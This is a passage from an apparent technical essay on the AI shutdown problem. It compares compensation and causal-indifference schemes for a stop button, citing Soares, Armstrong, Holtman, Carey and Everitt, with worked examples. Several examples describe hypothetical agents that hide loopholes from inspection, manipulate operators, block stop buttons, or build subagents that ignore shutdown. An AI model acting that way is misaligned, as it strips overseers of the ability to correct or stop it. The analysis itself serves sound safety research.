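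Part of the relevant information isn't enough. The robot's traffic forecast, for example, is right only nine times out of ten. After a clear forecast, 74% of trips end without a press, and 72 of those 74 percentage points are trips on clear roads. The remaining 26% end with a press, and only 18 of those points are on clear roads. The three averages are therefore as follows:

| Facts on record before the press | Observed average | Interventional average | Average for the pressed cases |
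|---|---|---|---|
| Clear forecast | 14.7 | 14 | 11.9 |
| Clear forecast and clear roads | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Clear forecast and blocked roads | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Applying the covariance formula to each history separately and averaging the results shows that, with the average per history, the agent's expected total is E[N₀] minus the average covariance within a history. For the robot, that covariance is −0.54 after either forecast, so its total is 10.54. The total is 11.5 when the bonus ignores the forecast and 10 when the history includes the roads, so using the forecast removes about two thirds of the incentive.

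A history can also determine whether the button is pressed. If the history records the coin flip, the arm causes the division by zero that Armstrong noted in 2010. After tails, the intervention gives a bonus of 0. The average for the pressed cases also gives 0, because it equals the interventional average when the button is pressed in every case with that history.

If the arm failed once in a hundred times, the agent would occasionally see tails without a press and find that it was worth 0, so the observed average would be usable again. With the coin recorded in the history, the bonus would then be 0 and the perverse incentive would disappear, even under the conditional formula. The original example depends on both a conditional average and a history that omits the coin.

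### When only the operator knows the reason

People often press the button because they have noticed something the agent hasn't. Suppose the agent's equipment has a fault with probability 0.2, and the fault makes continuing worth 0 instead of 10. The agent can't detect the fault itself. It can invite the operator to inspect the equipment, in which case the operator presses the button if there is a fault, or it can prevent the inspection and continue.

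Without an inspection, the agent expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. With one, the covariance is 0 − 0.2 × 8 = −1.6, so inviting the inspection is worth 10 under the observed average (8 + 1.6 / 0.8), 9.6 under the interventional average (8 + 1.6) and 8 under the average for the pressed cases. The average per history also gives 9.6 because, although the fault existed before the press, the agent has no record of it and so can't condition on it. Only the average for the pressed cases uses the press as evidence of a fault, which reduces the bonus for inviting the inspection to 0.

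The larger totals look like an advantage here. An agent with the interventional bonus would give up as much as 1.6 units of normal utility to have its equipment inspected. An agent with the average for the pressed cases is exactly indifferent, so it would avoid the inspection to escape the smallest inconvenience. Why is the extra incentive welcome here but objectionable in the coin example?

The formulas can't distinguish the two. If a coin lands tails with probability 0.2 and an arm presses the button on tails, B and N₀ have the same joint distribution as in the inspection, so building the arm is also worth 10, 9.6 or 8. But with the inspection, the operator learns about a real fault, which someone can then repair, and still decides whether to press the button, while the arm gives nobody useful information and takes that decision away. None of this appears in N₀ or B, so the reward is the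 same whether the fault would injure someone or only slow the work down.

The incentive can also make the agent prefer equipment that may be faulty. Suppose it can choose between a reliable design worth 8.5 and a design with a possible fault, worth 8 on average. If the operator inspects the equipment either way, the agent values the second design at 9.6 under the interventional average and at 10 under the observed average, so in both cases it picks the worse design. Under the average for the pressed cases, it picks the reliable design.

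A more serious problem arises when the operator disagrees with U_N. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers' first attempt at U_N may be flawed, which is one reason to have a button. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the agent's work exploits a loophole, so that the value of continuing under U_N is 20 instead of 10, even though the programmers don't want the result. An inspection would reveal the loophole, and the operator would press the button. Presses now occur in the cases where continuing has the highest value under U_N, and the covariance is 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 12 = +1.6.

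| What the inspection may reveal | Inspection, observed average | Inspection, interventional average | Inspection, average for the pressed cases | No inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault, worth 0 | 10 | 9.6 | 8 | 8 |
| A loophole, worth 20 | 10 | 10.4 | 12 | 12 |

Under the same two definitions that gave the agent an incentive to report a fault, it now has an incentive to hide a loophole. It would give up to 2 units under the observed average, or 1.6 under the interventional average, to prevent the inspection. Soares and colleagues describe a worse version, in which the agent realises that its programmers would shut it down after news that is very good according to U_N, and tries to change the programmers.

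Designers who want the agent to invite inspections can reward this directly in U_N and use the average for the pressed cases as the bonus. If an inspection adds 0.5 to U_N, the agent gets 8.5 for inviting one and 8 for preventing it in the fault example, and 12.5 and 12 in the loophole example. The designers then choose the size of the incentive, and its sign doesn't change when the operator's judgment conflicts with U_N.

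## Setting the button by intervention, or holding it at its default value

An agent whose bonus is the average for the pressed cases values each first action at E[U_N | do(no press)], as the covariance formulas showed. Designers can drop the bonus and give the agent this objective directly. Before the button event, the agent then picks the action with the highest expected normal utility in a world where nobody can press the button. If someone does press it, the agent maximises U_S from then on, as before. Designers can calculate the new objective from trials with the button disconnected, without records of ordinary operation.

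### Interventions that really happen

Carey and Everitt credit causal indifference to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who also showed how to turn the intervention into a random event. Imagine a hidden three-sided die. With a very small probability ε it lands on a, and a mechanism keeps the button from going down. With the same probability it lands on b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but never the die. Its utility is q × U_N if the die shows a, (1 − q) × U_S if it shows b, and 0 in all other cases, where q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The agent therefore expects

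ε × (q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)]).

The agent gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, because neither makes any difference when the die shows a or b. It still obeys the button. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the operator presses half the time. After a press, the probability that the mechanism caused it is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In the other 99.8% of cases, nothing the agent does affects its utility, so it plans for the 0.2%, where U_S applies. If the button stays up, the agent plans for the cases in which the mechanism held it up, where U_N applies. Until the agent sees the button, it has a reason to gather resources and postpone important decisions, since it doesn't yet know which utility function will apply.

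Armstrong and O'Rourke generalise the die to any chance event whose probability the agent cannot affect. In their example, a robot at a concert hall hands out wristbands to people of drinking age and later works at the bar. It earns 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving anyone without one. It also loses 1 if it asks to see an ID, or if a human who checks 1% of the attendees at random finds that it made a mistake. A robot that maximises the total gives everybody a wristband, because the reward for serving a drink outweighs the small risk of being caught. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead count drinks only for the attendees whom the human checks, scoring 1 for a drink served to someone with a valid ID and −1 for one served to someone without. The wristband no longer affects the score for drinks, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes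 are old enough.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, replaces a chance event with a choice. The agent may refuse any change to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts for taking that action and refusing, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. If undisturbed work is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch lowers that value by 1 and the bonus is 0.1, the agent gets 10.1 for working and accepting, 10 for working and refusing, and at most 9.1 for unplugging. Hudson trained agents with such rewards in two small simulated grid worlds, where they learned the intended behaviour. The method depends on refusals carrying no penalty. If people punish an agent that refuses, the predicted value includes the punishment, and the agent has a reason to prevent it.

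### Planning in an edited model

The intervention can also apply only within the agent's planner. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that learn a model of the real world, edit it to make a "planning world", find the best action there, and then take that action in reality. In one design, the real agent stops when someone presses a button, when a time limit runs out, or when its expected utility in the planning world rises above a cap. In the planning world, the agent keeps working after any of these events, so it has no direct reason to prevent people from pressing the button.

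A similar edit protects a terminal through which people correct the agent's reward function. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An agent that plans with the unedited model enters the new function. Holtman edits the model so that all later rewards depend on the current function. The agent then gains nothing by entering a new one, so it makes paperclips.

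Holtman calls these worlds counterfactual, but the agent does a rung-two calculation. It changes a mechanism and averages over what follows, without inferring the noise behind an outcome it has observed. Holtman's introductory example, a dice game, does contain a rung-three claim. A player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die, and in the edited game the red die has a six on every side. Holtman gives 5/6 as the probability that the edited game produces the higher total. That is right if the green die shows the same number in both games. If the player rolls it separately for each game, the probability is 20/27. The planning agents need only the average total in the edited game, which is 9.5 either way.

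### Bad bets and buttons that fail

An agent that plans with the button set by intervention ignores the connection between the button and the operator's wish to press it. Taylor pointed out that others could exploit this by offering the agent bets. Suppose the operator pushes the button half the time, and a neighbour offers the delivery robot a bet. If the operator pushes the button, the robot receives 3 if the button stays up and pays 2 if it goes down. The button works, so the robot would lose 1 on average. But if the robot maximises E[U_N | do(no press)], it plans as if the button never goes down, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It would accept even if it had to pay 1,000 after losing.

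The second term in Taylor's formula makes the problem less severe if U_S also counts the money. When q is one half, the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. It still accepts, but would refuse if the loss were larger than the prize.

Restoring the compensation doesn't help. An agent that receives the average for the pressed cases ranks its first actions the same way, and its bonus after a press includes the 3 it would have won if the button had stayed up. This problem may be unavoidable for indifferent agents. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions. The first is a weak form of indifference to an event such as a shutdown, which seems necessary for any robustly indifferent agent. The second is having sane preferences between actions that leave the event equally likely, such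 as accepting or refusing a bet on the button.

The agent also ignores advance warnings of a press. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the button goes down, and the agent sees the coin in time to prepare. Preparing to continue adds 4 to U_N, and preparing to shut down adds 3 to U_S. With equal weights, the agent values these preparations at 2 and 1.5, so it always prepares to continue, even when the coin has made a press certain. If it followed the coin, it would gain 3.5 on average instead of 2. Whether this is a defect is disputed. The coin affects outcomes only through the button, which the designers wanted the agent to disregard. But an agent that noticed its operators were about to stop it could usefully begin to wind down its work.

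Taylor's other objection concerns what people do when a button fails. If the operator pushes the button and it stays up, the operator may try to stop the robot by other means, such as calling a tow truck. Suppose the operator tries to press the button half the time, and the truck reduces normal utility from 10 to 0. With the button held up, continuing then has an expected utility of 5. If the robot can give up 1 unit of utility to persuade the operator not to call the truck, its expected utility rises to 9, so it manipulates the operator. In reality the button almost always works, so the truck would hardly ever come, and the robot is guarding against a situation that occurs mainly in its own planning.

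Holtman reports the same effect from earlier simulations. The agent with the terminal plans in a world where people have no working terminal and end up physically attacking the agent. It plans a response to those attacks and takes the same actions in reality. Holtman also warns that an agent planning to threaten people into making paperclips may first block access to the stop button, because its model predicts that people give in more readily without one.

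Designers can reduce this problem by intervening earlier in the chain of causes. Carey and Everitt set the human's request instead of the button, so the agent plans for a world in which the operator never asks for a shutdown and nobody pushes a button that fails. But the operator still has the same reasons for wanting a shutdown. An operator who has seen the robot drive into a crowd may call the truck without touching the button.

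### Subagents

Soares and colleagues also want the agent to build other agents only if those agents obey the shutdown command. Their own compensation doesn't achieve this, for the same reason that it doesn't lead the robot to maintain its shutdown equipment. Suppose the robot can hire one of two helpers. The first stops when the operator presses the button, and with it U_N is 10 and U_S is 2. The second is slightly more productive, so U_N is 10.1, but it keeps working after a press, so U_S is −50.

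| Objective | Helper that stops | Helper that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation of Soares and colleagues | 10 | 10.1 |
| E[U_N given do(no press)] alone | 10 | 10.1 |
| Both terms, equal weights | 6 | −19.95 |

With the compensation, the penalty term cancels U_S, so the robot chooses the more productive helper. The direct objective without a second term has the same fault, because the robot has no reason to prepare for a press in a world where nobody can press the button. Holtman makes this point about the planning agents, arguing that giving a subagent a working stop would not increase the reward in the planning world, so the agent is unlikely to include one. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping subagents unsolved.

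The two-term objective repairs this failure, because E[U_S | do(press)] falls when a subagent won't stop. It doesn't bring back an incentive to influence the button, because the weights are fixed. Designers could add 1,000 to U_S without giving the robot a reason to cause a press. But the scale of U_S matters. In this example, the robot chooses the disobedient helper again once q exceeds 52/52.1, or about 0.998.

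Carey and Everitt prove a general version. Their causal indifference algorithm chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)],

where U_S is −k if the agent or any of its subagents keeps running, and 0 otherwise. If k is large enough, the agent shuts down whenever someone asks it to, as long as some policy would allow it to obey. For the original compensation, they have to assume that the agent can still obey after any first action it might find optimal, which rules out disobedient subagents by assumption. The guarantee is also weaker there, because it covers only the requests that people actually make. For causal indifference it covers a request made by intervention as well.

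Both results assume that an agent with no interest in influencing the request will leave the human able to make it when it is needed. Carey and Everitt give an example in which this is false. The human wants a shutdown half the time and, if left alone, asks for one in exactly those cases. Manipulating the human increases the agent's normal reward for reasons unrelated to the request, but it also makes the human less likely to ask. Both algorithms manipulate the human, whose expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had been shut down. Causal indifference removes the agent's motive for changing the request, but it doesn't prevent the agent from changing it as a side effect.

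The two-term objective fixes only one of the three failures, the one involving subagents. The agent still makes bad bets and still has a reason to stop people from resisting when a button fails.

### Holding the button at its default

The bad bets arise because do() cuts the button off from everything that normally influences it. Another group of definitions cuts only the agent's own influence. They hold the button at the value it would have had if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. Write B(d) for whether someone presses the button under the default action d, and N(a) and S(a) for the normal and shutdown utility under the action a that the agent is considering. The agent then maximises

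V(a) = E[(1 − B(d)) × N(a) + B(d) × S(a)].

An agent with this objective refuses the neighbour's bet. Under the default, the button goes down whenever the operator pushes it, so the agent correctly expects to lose 1.

Armstrong's stratified indifference is an objective of this form. In Armstrong's example, humans will later choose one of two utility functions, u or v, with equal probability. The agent holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket wins, the agent can raise the chosen function to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent arranges for the humans to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. Then u is worth 1 whenever they choose it, and a compensation that raises v to the observed average of u gives the agent a utility of 1 in every case.

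Stratified indifference instead scores each case by the function the humans would have chosen if the agent had done nothing. Leaving the choice alone is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325. The manipulation is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, because a winning ticket always goes towards u, even in cases that count towards v. The agent therefore leaves the choice alone.

This objective weakens human control. It depends on what people would have chosen under the default, so the agent has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism through which they actually choose. If the agent could control its later self, it would make that self follow the hypothetical choice and, in some cases, ignore a real shutdown command.

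### Why the default is on rung three

V(a) is an average, and the agent that maximises it is risk-neutral. But V(a) combines the button's state under one action with the utility under another, and the agent can take only one of these actions in any given case. The average for the pressed cases avoided this problem because the operator's decision and the robot's score followed the same action, and cutting the wire revealed both.

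Suppose the operator presses the button half the time under the default. Action a yields a normal utility of 10 or 0 with equal probability, action b always yields 6, and U_S is 0. Action b scores 0.5 × 6 = 3. Action a's score depends on which of its outcomes coincide with the presses that would have happened under the default.

| Presses under the default | Score of a | Score of b | Better action |
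|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on the bad outcomes of a | 5 | 3 | a |
| Are unrelated to the outcomes of a | 2.5 | 3 | b |
| Fall on the good outcomes of a | 0 | 3 | b |

More generally, let r be the probability of a press under the default in the cases where a would yield 10. Action a then scores 0.5 × 10 × (1 − r) = 5 − 5r, which beats 3 only if r is below 0.4. No experiment with a single action can determine r, because the results are the same in all three rows of the table. Trials of the default show presses half the time, trials of a with the button disconnected show 10 half the time, and trials of b always show 6. So the choice of causal mechanism changes which action is best, whereas E[U_N | do(no press)] is higher for b in every row, at 6 compared with 5 for a.

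Trials of a with the button connected don't help either. They show whether the operator presses under a, but the agent may have changed the operator's mind by taking that action. To see both quantities in one case, an experimenter would have to separate the action's effect on the operator from its other effects, for instance by showing the operator a convincing simulation of the default while the robot carries out a. If a has no effect on the operator, ordinary trials reveal r, but then the default is unnecessary.

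### Recording the shared causes

The ambiguity disappears if the history contains every fact that influences both the press under the default and the utility under the other action. Within a history h of this kind, the two are independent, so the score splits into parts that each involve one action:

V(a) = average over h of [P(no press | do(d), h) × E[N(a) | h] + P(press | do(d), h) × E[S(a) | h]].

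Suppose action a yields 10 on clear roads and 0 on blocked ones. Under the default, the operator presses with probability 0.2 on clear roads and 0.8 on blocked ones, as before. Action a then scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 and beats b. If the operator's habits were reversed, a would score 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 and lose to b. If the roads are the only shared cause, designers can tell these two cases apart by sorting each action's trials according to the state of the roads.

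An incomplete record can also settle the choice. Suppose the designers have only the traffic forecast, which is right nine times out of ten. After a clear forecast, trials of *a* yield 10 in 90% of cases, and trials of the default end in a press in 26%. So a good outcome coincides with a press in between 16% and 26% of cases, and *a* scores between 6.4 and 7.4, against 0.74 × 6 = 4.44 for *b*. After a blocked forecast, *a* yields 10 in 10% of cases and presses occur in 74%, so *a* scores between 0 and 1, against 1.56 for *b*. The agent should choose *a* after a clear forecast and *b* after a blocked one, whatever the mechanism. Averaged over both forecasts, the score of *a* lies between 3.2 and 4.2, whereas without the forecast it could lie anywhere between 0 and 5.

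Stratified indifference uses a similar record. The calculation starts from what the humans would have chosen under the default and works out what this implies about everything the action cannot affect. It then switches to the action under consideration and recalculates the rest. These are the steps of abduction, action and prediction, applied only to the variables in the model. The calculation redraws any randomness that enters after the action, so the result is right only if the model includes all the shared causes. In the lottery example, Armstrong assumes that the humans' default choice is independent of whether the ticket wins.

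### The policy counterfactual and its general form

Armstrong and O'Rourke define a version called the policy counterfactual for agents that act over many steps. They choose a default policy and ask whether the button event would have happened if the agent had followed it throughout. To calculate this, they infer the probability of each possible starting state from the actual history, replay the default policy from each state, and average the probability of the event across these states. The result determines the weight of each reward function.

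For the concert robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke choose the default of always asking for an ID. This policy performs badly, with an expected reward of −1, but it works as a standard of comparison. Under it, an attendee would receive a wristband if and only if they were old enough. The robot's rewards for drinks therefore depend on the attendee's age and no longer on the wristband it gave them, so it serves only people it believes to be old enough. Whether an attendee would have received a wristband under the default is unambiguous, because age is part of the starting state and determines what the ID check would have found.

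When some of the randomness comes after the starting state, the result depends on how the designers wrote the model, because the two branches share only that state. In the example with actions a and b, suppose a hidden starting state determines both the press under the default and the outcome of a. The history after a then reveals that state, and a scores 5 or 0 depending on how presses are paired with outcomes. If chance instead decides each of them after the agent acts, the history carries no information about the press, so the event has probability one half in every case and a scores 2.5. The agent cannot distinguish these models by experiment, as with Armstrong's equivalent environments.

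Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the method doesn't suit designers who want people to control the agent through the real button, because the reward depends on a hypothetical event. For that purpose, they recommend the approach that uses random checks.

Both groups of definitions are path-specific objectives, a class that Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt introduced in 2022. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects along some causal paths and blocks the others. Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as the special case that blocks the path from the agent's first action to the human's request. The designers still have to decide what value the objective uses for the request. A fixed value gives a rung-two objective, while the value the request would have had in the same case under a default action generally gives a rung-three one.

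Designers can also draw the value at random, with the frequency it has under the default but independently of everything else. In the example, this gives a score of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for a and 3 for b, whatever the true pairing. They can calculate these scores from single-action trials, but the random draw breaks the connection between the operator's reasons and the button, so the agent will again accept the neighbour's bet.

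## Why the pairing of noise averages out for a risk-neutral agent

If an objective holds the button at its default value, the best action can depend on which presses coincide with which outcomes, and trials of one action at a time don't reveal that. The compensation is less demanding. A comment under Raemon's (2025) LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives an example. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London, where he will receive £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses the button, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and he receives a payment that keeps his expected reward the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral when the button is pressed, the payment is £10.

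Traffic can change during the day, so the commenter suggests that a device could calculate the payment from the expected traffic at the moment of the press, or an actuary could calculate it afterwards, "knowing everything that happened". The commenter calls the formal details "pretty flexible".

Suppose the press comes two hours before midnight, and there is a 50% chance that a procession blocks the way to the bridge. The walk to the bridge takes 30 minutes with the procession and 10 without it. The device uses the average of 20 minutes, so it calculates the bridge's value as £100, subtracts the £90 Bob can expect at the cathedral, and pays £10. The actuary finds out about the procession later and values the bridge at £90 or £110, so Bob receives either nothing or £20, which also averages £10.

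The two methods give different payments if Alice has heard about the procession and presses the button because of it. The device, which has no information about the procession, still pays £10, while the actuary pays nothing every time. The methods agree again if the device's calculation counts the press as evidence of a procession. So either the actuary's payment or an average can be used, provided the average takes the press into account.

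### The mean of the payments

In general, given a press and a history, the mean per-trajectory payment equals the average for the pressed cases with that history. As before, h is the history, τ is everything recorded after the button event, and N₀ is the normal utility a case would yield without a press. We use u for one complete setting of the exogenous noise and N₀(u) for the normal utility it produces without a press.

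1. After a trajectory τ, abduction gives a probability for each u that could have produced it. The payment is the average of N₀ under these probabilities, Σ_u P(u | press, h, τ) × N₀(u).
2. To find the mean payment, weight each trajectory by its own probability: Σ_τ P(τ | press, h) × Σ_u P(u | press, h, τ) × N₀(u).
3. The product P(τ | press, h) × P(u | press, h, τ) is the probability that τ and u occur together, P(u, τ | press, h).
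4. Every u leads to some trajectory, so adding up P(u, τ | press, h) over all trajectories gives P(u | press, h).
5. The mean payment is therefore Σ_u P(u | press, h) × N₀(u), which is E[N₀ | press, h].

This is an instance of the law of total expectation, by which the average of group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average. Here each trajectory defines a group of noise settings.

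The agent's behaviour after the press affects which trajectory goes with which noise, so it matters in steps 2 and 3. It has no effect on the last line, because P(u | press, h) depends only on what happened up to the press, and N₀(u) is the score in a branch where the button was never pressed. So the mean compensation is the same whether the agent shuts down at once, shuts down slowly or refuses to shut down.

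For the delivery robot, the per-trajectory payments of 15 and 5 average 7 over the pressed trips, which equals the average for the pressed cases. A risk-neutral agent therefore ranks its first actions the same way under both definitions.

### Two published lemmas

Buesing and colleagues prove a closely related lemma. If we infer the noise behind each observation from ordinary operation, predict what would have happened under some intervention, and average the predictions, we get the distribution that carrying out the intervention would produce. The proof starts from the fact that an intervention changes mechanisms but not the distribution of the noise. It then splits that distribution into the parts inferred from each possible observation, which add up to the whole.

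The lemma averages over all observations, with and without a press. For the robot, the unpressed trips contribute their actual scores, which average 13, and the pressed trips contribute predictions, which average 7. The overall mean is 10, which is the interventional average. Compensation applies only to the pressed trips, so the relevant average is 7.

This difference matters for a shortcut that Buesing and colleagues derive from the lemma. If the noise terms are independent, a simulation can infer some of them from the observation, draw the rest afresh, and still predict correctly on average. But a designer who drew the roads afresh after each press would give the robot an average compensation of 10 instead of 7, because the roads influenced the operator's decision. The shortcut is safe for noise that is unrelated to the history and the press, such as whether the customer is at home.

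Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove a version even closer to the result for the bonus. They consider a hospital that wants to use records of patients treated by physicians to evaluate a treatment policy learned by a computer. Their lemma holds a patient's first observation fixed, much as the compensation holds the history fixed. Among patients with the same first observation, the new policy's expected reward equals the average reward it would have earned on the recorded cases. They use this to split the overall difference in reward between the two policies into differences for individual patients, so that doctors can review the cases in which the new policy would have changed the reward most.

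The split depends on the causal mechanism. Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with an outcome that has four categories, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. A mechanism can produce these probabilities by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per category, each as long as that category's probability, and drawing a random number to select a segment. Reordering the segments doesn't change how often each category occurs under either action, but it can change which outcomes under the two actions share the same random number.

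Let the first action stand for a press and the second for no press, and suppose that category 1 is worth 1 without a press, category 2 is worth 2, and so on. The per-trajectory payments then follow from the two orders that Oberst and Sontag compare:

| Category after the press | Probability | Payment with segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Payment with segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
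| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 4 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean payment | | 3.25 | 3.25 |

A doctor who wants to know what would have happened to a patient in category 2 gets two different answers, and the data are consistent with both. An agent that cares only about the mean payment doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

The same holds for any two mechanisms that separately give the right distribution of trajectories after a press and the right distribution of the normal utility that the pressed cases would have had without it. The last line of the proof contains only the second distribution. In the button example based on Armstrong's indistinguishable environments, the compensation is 5 + 10q after a score of 3 and 15 − 10q after a score of 1, where q measures how the two branches are paired. Each score occurs half the time, so the mean compensation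 is 10 whatever q is.

### News after the press

What the agent chooses to find out after the press can change its payment without changing the expected payment. Suppose a hidden fair coin, independent of the press, has determined whether continuing would have been worth 10 or 0. If the agent leaves the coin alone, the record contains no information about it and the payment is 5. If the agent looks and the result goes on record, the payment is 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected payment is still 5.

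Stopping after a favorable reading doesn't help the agent. Suppose it has a sensor that reads the coin correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The agent takes one reading, stops if it is heads, and otherwise takes a second.

| Readings on record | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | 8 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.16 | 5 |
| Tails, then tails | 0.34 | 0.59 |

With this strategy the agent receives at least 5 in 66% of cases. But two tails in a row are strong evidence that continuing was worth nothing, and the low payments in those cases bring the mean back to 0.5 × 8 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.34 × 0.59 = 5.

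This is true at every later moment in the pressed branch, because the proof also works if h includes part of what happened after the press. Whatever the agent does next, the average of its updated expected compensation therefore equals its present expected compensation, which makes the expected compensation a martingale. New information can raise or lower it, but the agent can't choose which. Since every option has the same expected compensation, the agent chooses among them by U_S alone. It may still have a reason under U_S to look at the coin, if the result would help it shut down properly.

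Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if, after any history, its expected probability is the same under every policy. In their example of a robot at a concert hall, half the attendees are old enough to drink, and an attendee's appearance matches their age group two times out of three. A person who looks old enough is old enough with probability 2/3. If the robot asks for an ID, this probability rises to 1 two thirds of the time and falls to 0 one third of the time, so it still averages 2/3. Whether the person has a wristband is riggable, because the robot can hand one over. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that what would have happened under a fixed default policy is always unriggable. The normal utility forgone after a press is unriggable for the same reason, since the agent can learn about the noise after the press but can't change it.

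The argument requires the record to contain everything the agent's later choices depend on. Suppose the agent can look at the coin in private and record the result only if it is heads. If the actuary assumes that an empty record means the agent never looked, the payment is 10 for heads and 5 for tails, or 7.5 on average. An actuary who knows the agent's habit treats the empty record as proof of tails and pays nothing, so the average is 5 again, but this actuary has to know the agent's policy as well as its environment. The models of Buesing and colleagues and of Armstrong avoid this problem because their agents act only on a history of observations and actions, and the inference uses that whole history.

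### What the argument assumes

The proof shows that two payments have the same mean. For an agent to behave identically under both, five further conditions have to hold.

1. The agent's total utility is linear in the payment. It adds the payment to its other utility and maximises the expected sum. An agent that dislikes risk, or whose payments have an upper limit, also cares about their spread.
2. The model has the right distribution for each branch. Buesing and colleagues likewise assume that the model matches the environment when they prove that their estimates are unbiased. If the payment is 15 after a score of 3 and 5 after a score of 1, but pressed trips score 3 in 60% of cases instead of half, the mean payment is 11 instead of 10. The distribution of the pressed branch has to be right for every policy the agent might follow after the press.
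3. The hypothetical continuation uses no knowledge that the agent would have lacked. N₀ has to be what Bob would have earned by choosing his route without knowing about the procession. An actuary who assumes that he would have picked the fastest route in hindsight pays too much on average, which gives Bob a reason to want a press.
4. The penalty doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press. The actuary may wait to find out how long the walk to the bridge would have taken, but must subtract the £90 that Bob could expect at the cathedral when the press came. If the actuary subtracted what Bob actually earned there, he would have no reason to hurry to the cathedral, or to go at all.
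5. The payment reveals nothing useful while the agent still has decisions to make. A payment of 10 tells the agent that the coin landed heads, whereas a payment of 5 tells it nothing. If that information could help the agent earn more U_S, the two definitions could lead to different behaviour even though their means are equal.

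## Payments that depend on what happens after the press

Designers who calculate the compensation after the shutdown can use the whole record, including what the agent did after the press. Four mistakes in this calculation give even a risk-neutral agent a new incentive. One changes how the agent shuts down, and the others can lead it to seek a press or avoid evidence.

### Subtracting the shutdown utility actually earned

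Suppose the delivery robot can shut down carefully, which earns a U_S of 10, or carelessly, which earns 2. An actuary later works out that the trip would have earned N₀ without the press. To leave the robot with exactly that amount, the actuary adds N₀ and subtracts the shutdown utility the robot really earned. The total after either kind of shutdown is

U_S + (N₀ − U_S) = N₀.

The robot therefore has no reason to shut down carefully, or to shut down at all. The mistake is easy to overlook until somebody presses the button, because the robot is still indifferent to the press itself. If the actuary instead subtracts the 10 that the robot could expect when the press came, a careful shutdown gives N₀ and a careless one gives N₀ − 8.

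Soares and colleagues subtract the expected shutdown utility in their compensation f. This expectation depends on the agent's second action, which the agent chooses to maximise a total that contains f. The definition is still not circular, because f is the same for every second action the agent compares, so the agent can ignore it. If the formula subtracted the actual U_S instead, it would be circular, because every second action would give the same total and nothing would determine which one the agent takes.

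*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a method that also removes U_S from the total. It pairs every world in which a shutdown signal gets through with a world that is identical except that something blocks the signal, and it gives the first world the utility of the second. Losing U_S may not matter if the signal itself cuts the power, but it does matter for a robot that has to park and hand over its parcels. Armstrong's corrections for groups of worlds avoid this problem because each pressed world keeps its own utility and only gains a constant. They work only if nothing the agent could learn before the event would change the relative odds of the worlds within a group.

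Armstrong and O'Rourke give the agent the correction one step after the change of reward. From then on, the agent can gain only by doing well under the new reward. They warn that the correction isn't stable, because the agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. They suggest fixing this by subtracting only a share 1 − ε of the expected reward, for a small ε.

This remedy makes the robot slightly prefer a press. The pressed branch is worth the normal utility forgone plus ε times the expected shutdown utility. If ε is 0.01 and the robot expects a U_S of 10, a press is worth 0.1 more than no press. The same adjustment would only partly repair the actuary's mistake. Subtracting 99% of the U_S actually earned leaves a total of N₀ + 0.01 × U_S, so a careful shutdown is worth only 0.08 more than a careless one.

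A better repair is to subtract what a fixed reference policy would have earned in the same circumstances. Suppose a careful shutdown earns 12 on a dry road and 8 on a wet one, while a careless shutdown earns 4 on a dry road and 0 on a wet one. With careful shutdown as the reference, the actuary subtracts 12 if the road was dry and 8 if it was wet. On either road, a careful robot ends up with N₀ and a careless one with N₀ − 8. The payment can therefore depend on random conditions during the real shutdown, such as the weather, as long as it doesn't depend on the robot's own behaviour.

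The reference policy must score as high on average as the robot will. If it scores only 7 where the robot scores 10, a press is worth 3 more than no press, and the robot has a reason to cause one. If it scores higher than the robot can, the robot has a reason to prevent one. The natural choice is the best policy for U_S that uses only what the robot can observe. This repair doesn't make the robot maintain its shutdown equipment before a press, because the reference policy would have to work with the same equipment.

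### Baselines in policy-gradient learning

A similar rule applies in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the probability of each action according to its return, the total reward that followed it. They usually compare this return with a baseline, such as the average return in that situation.

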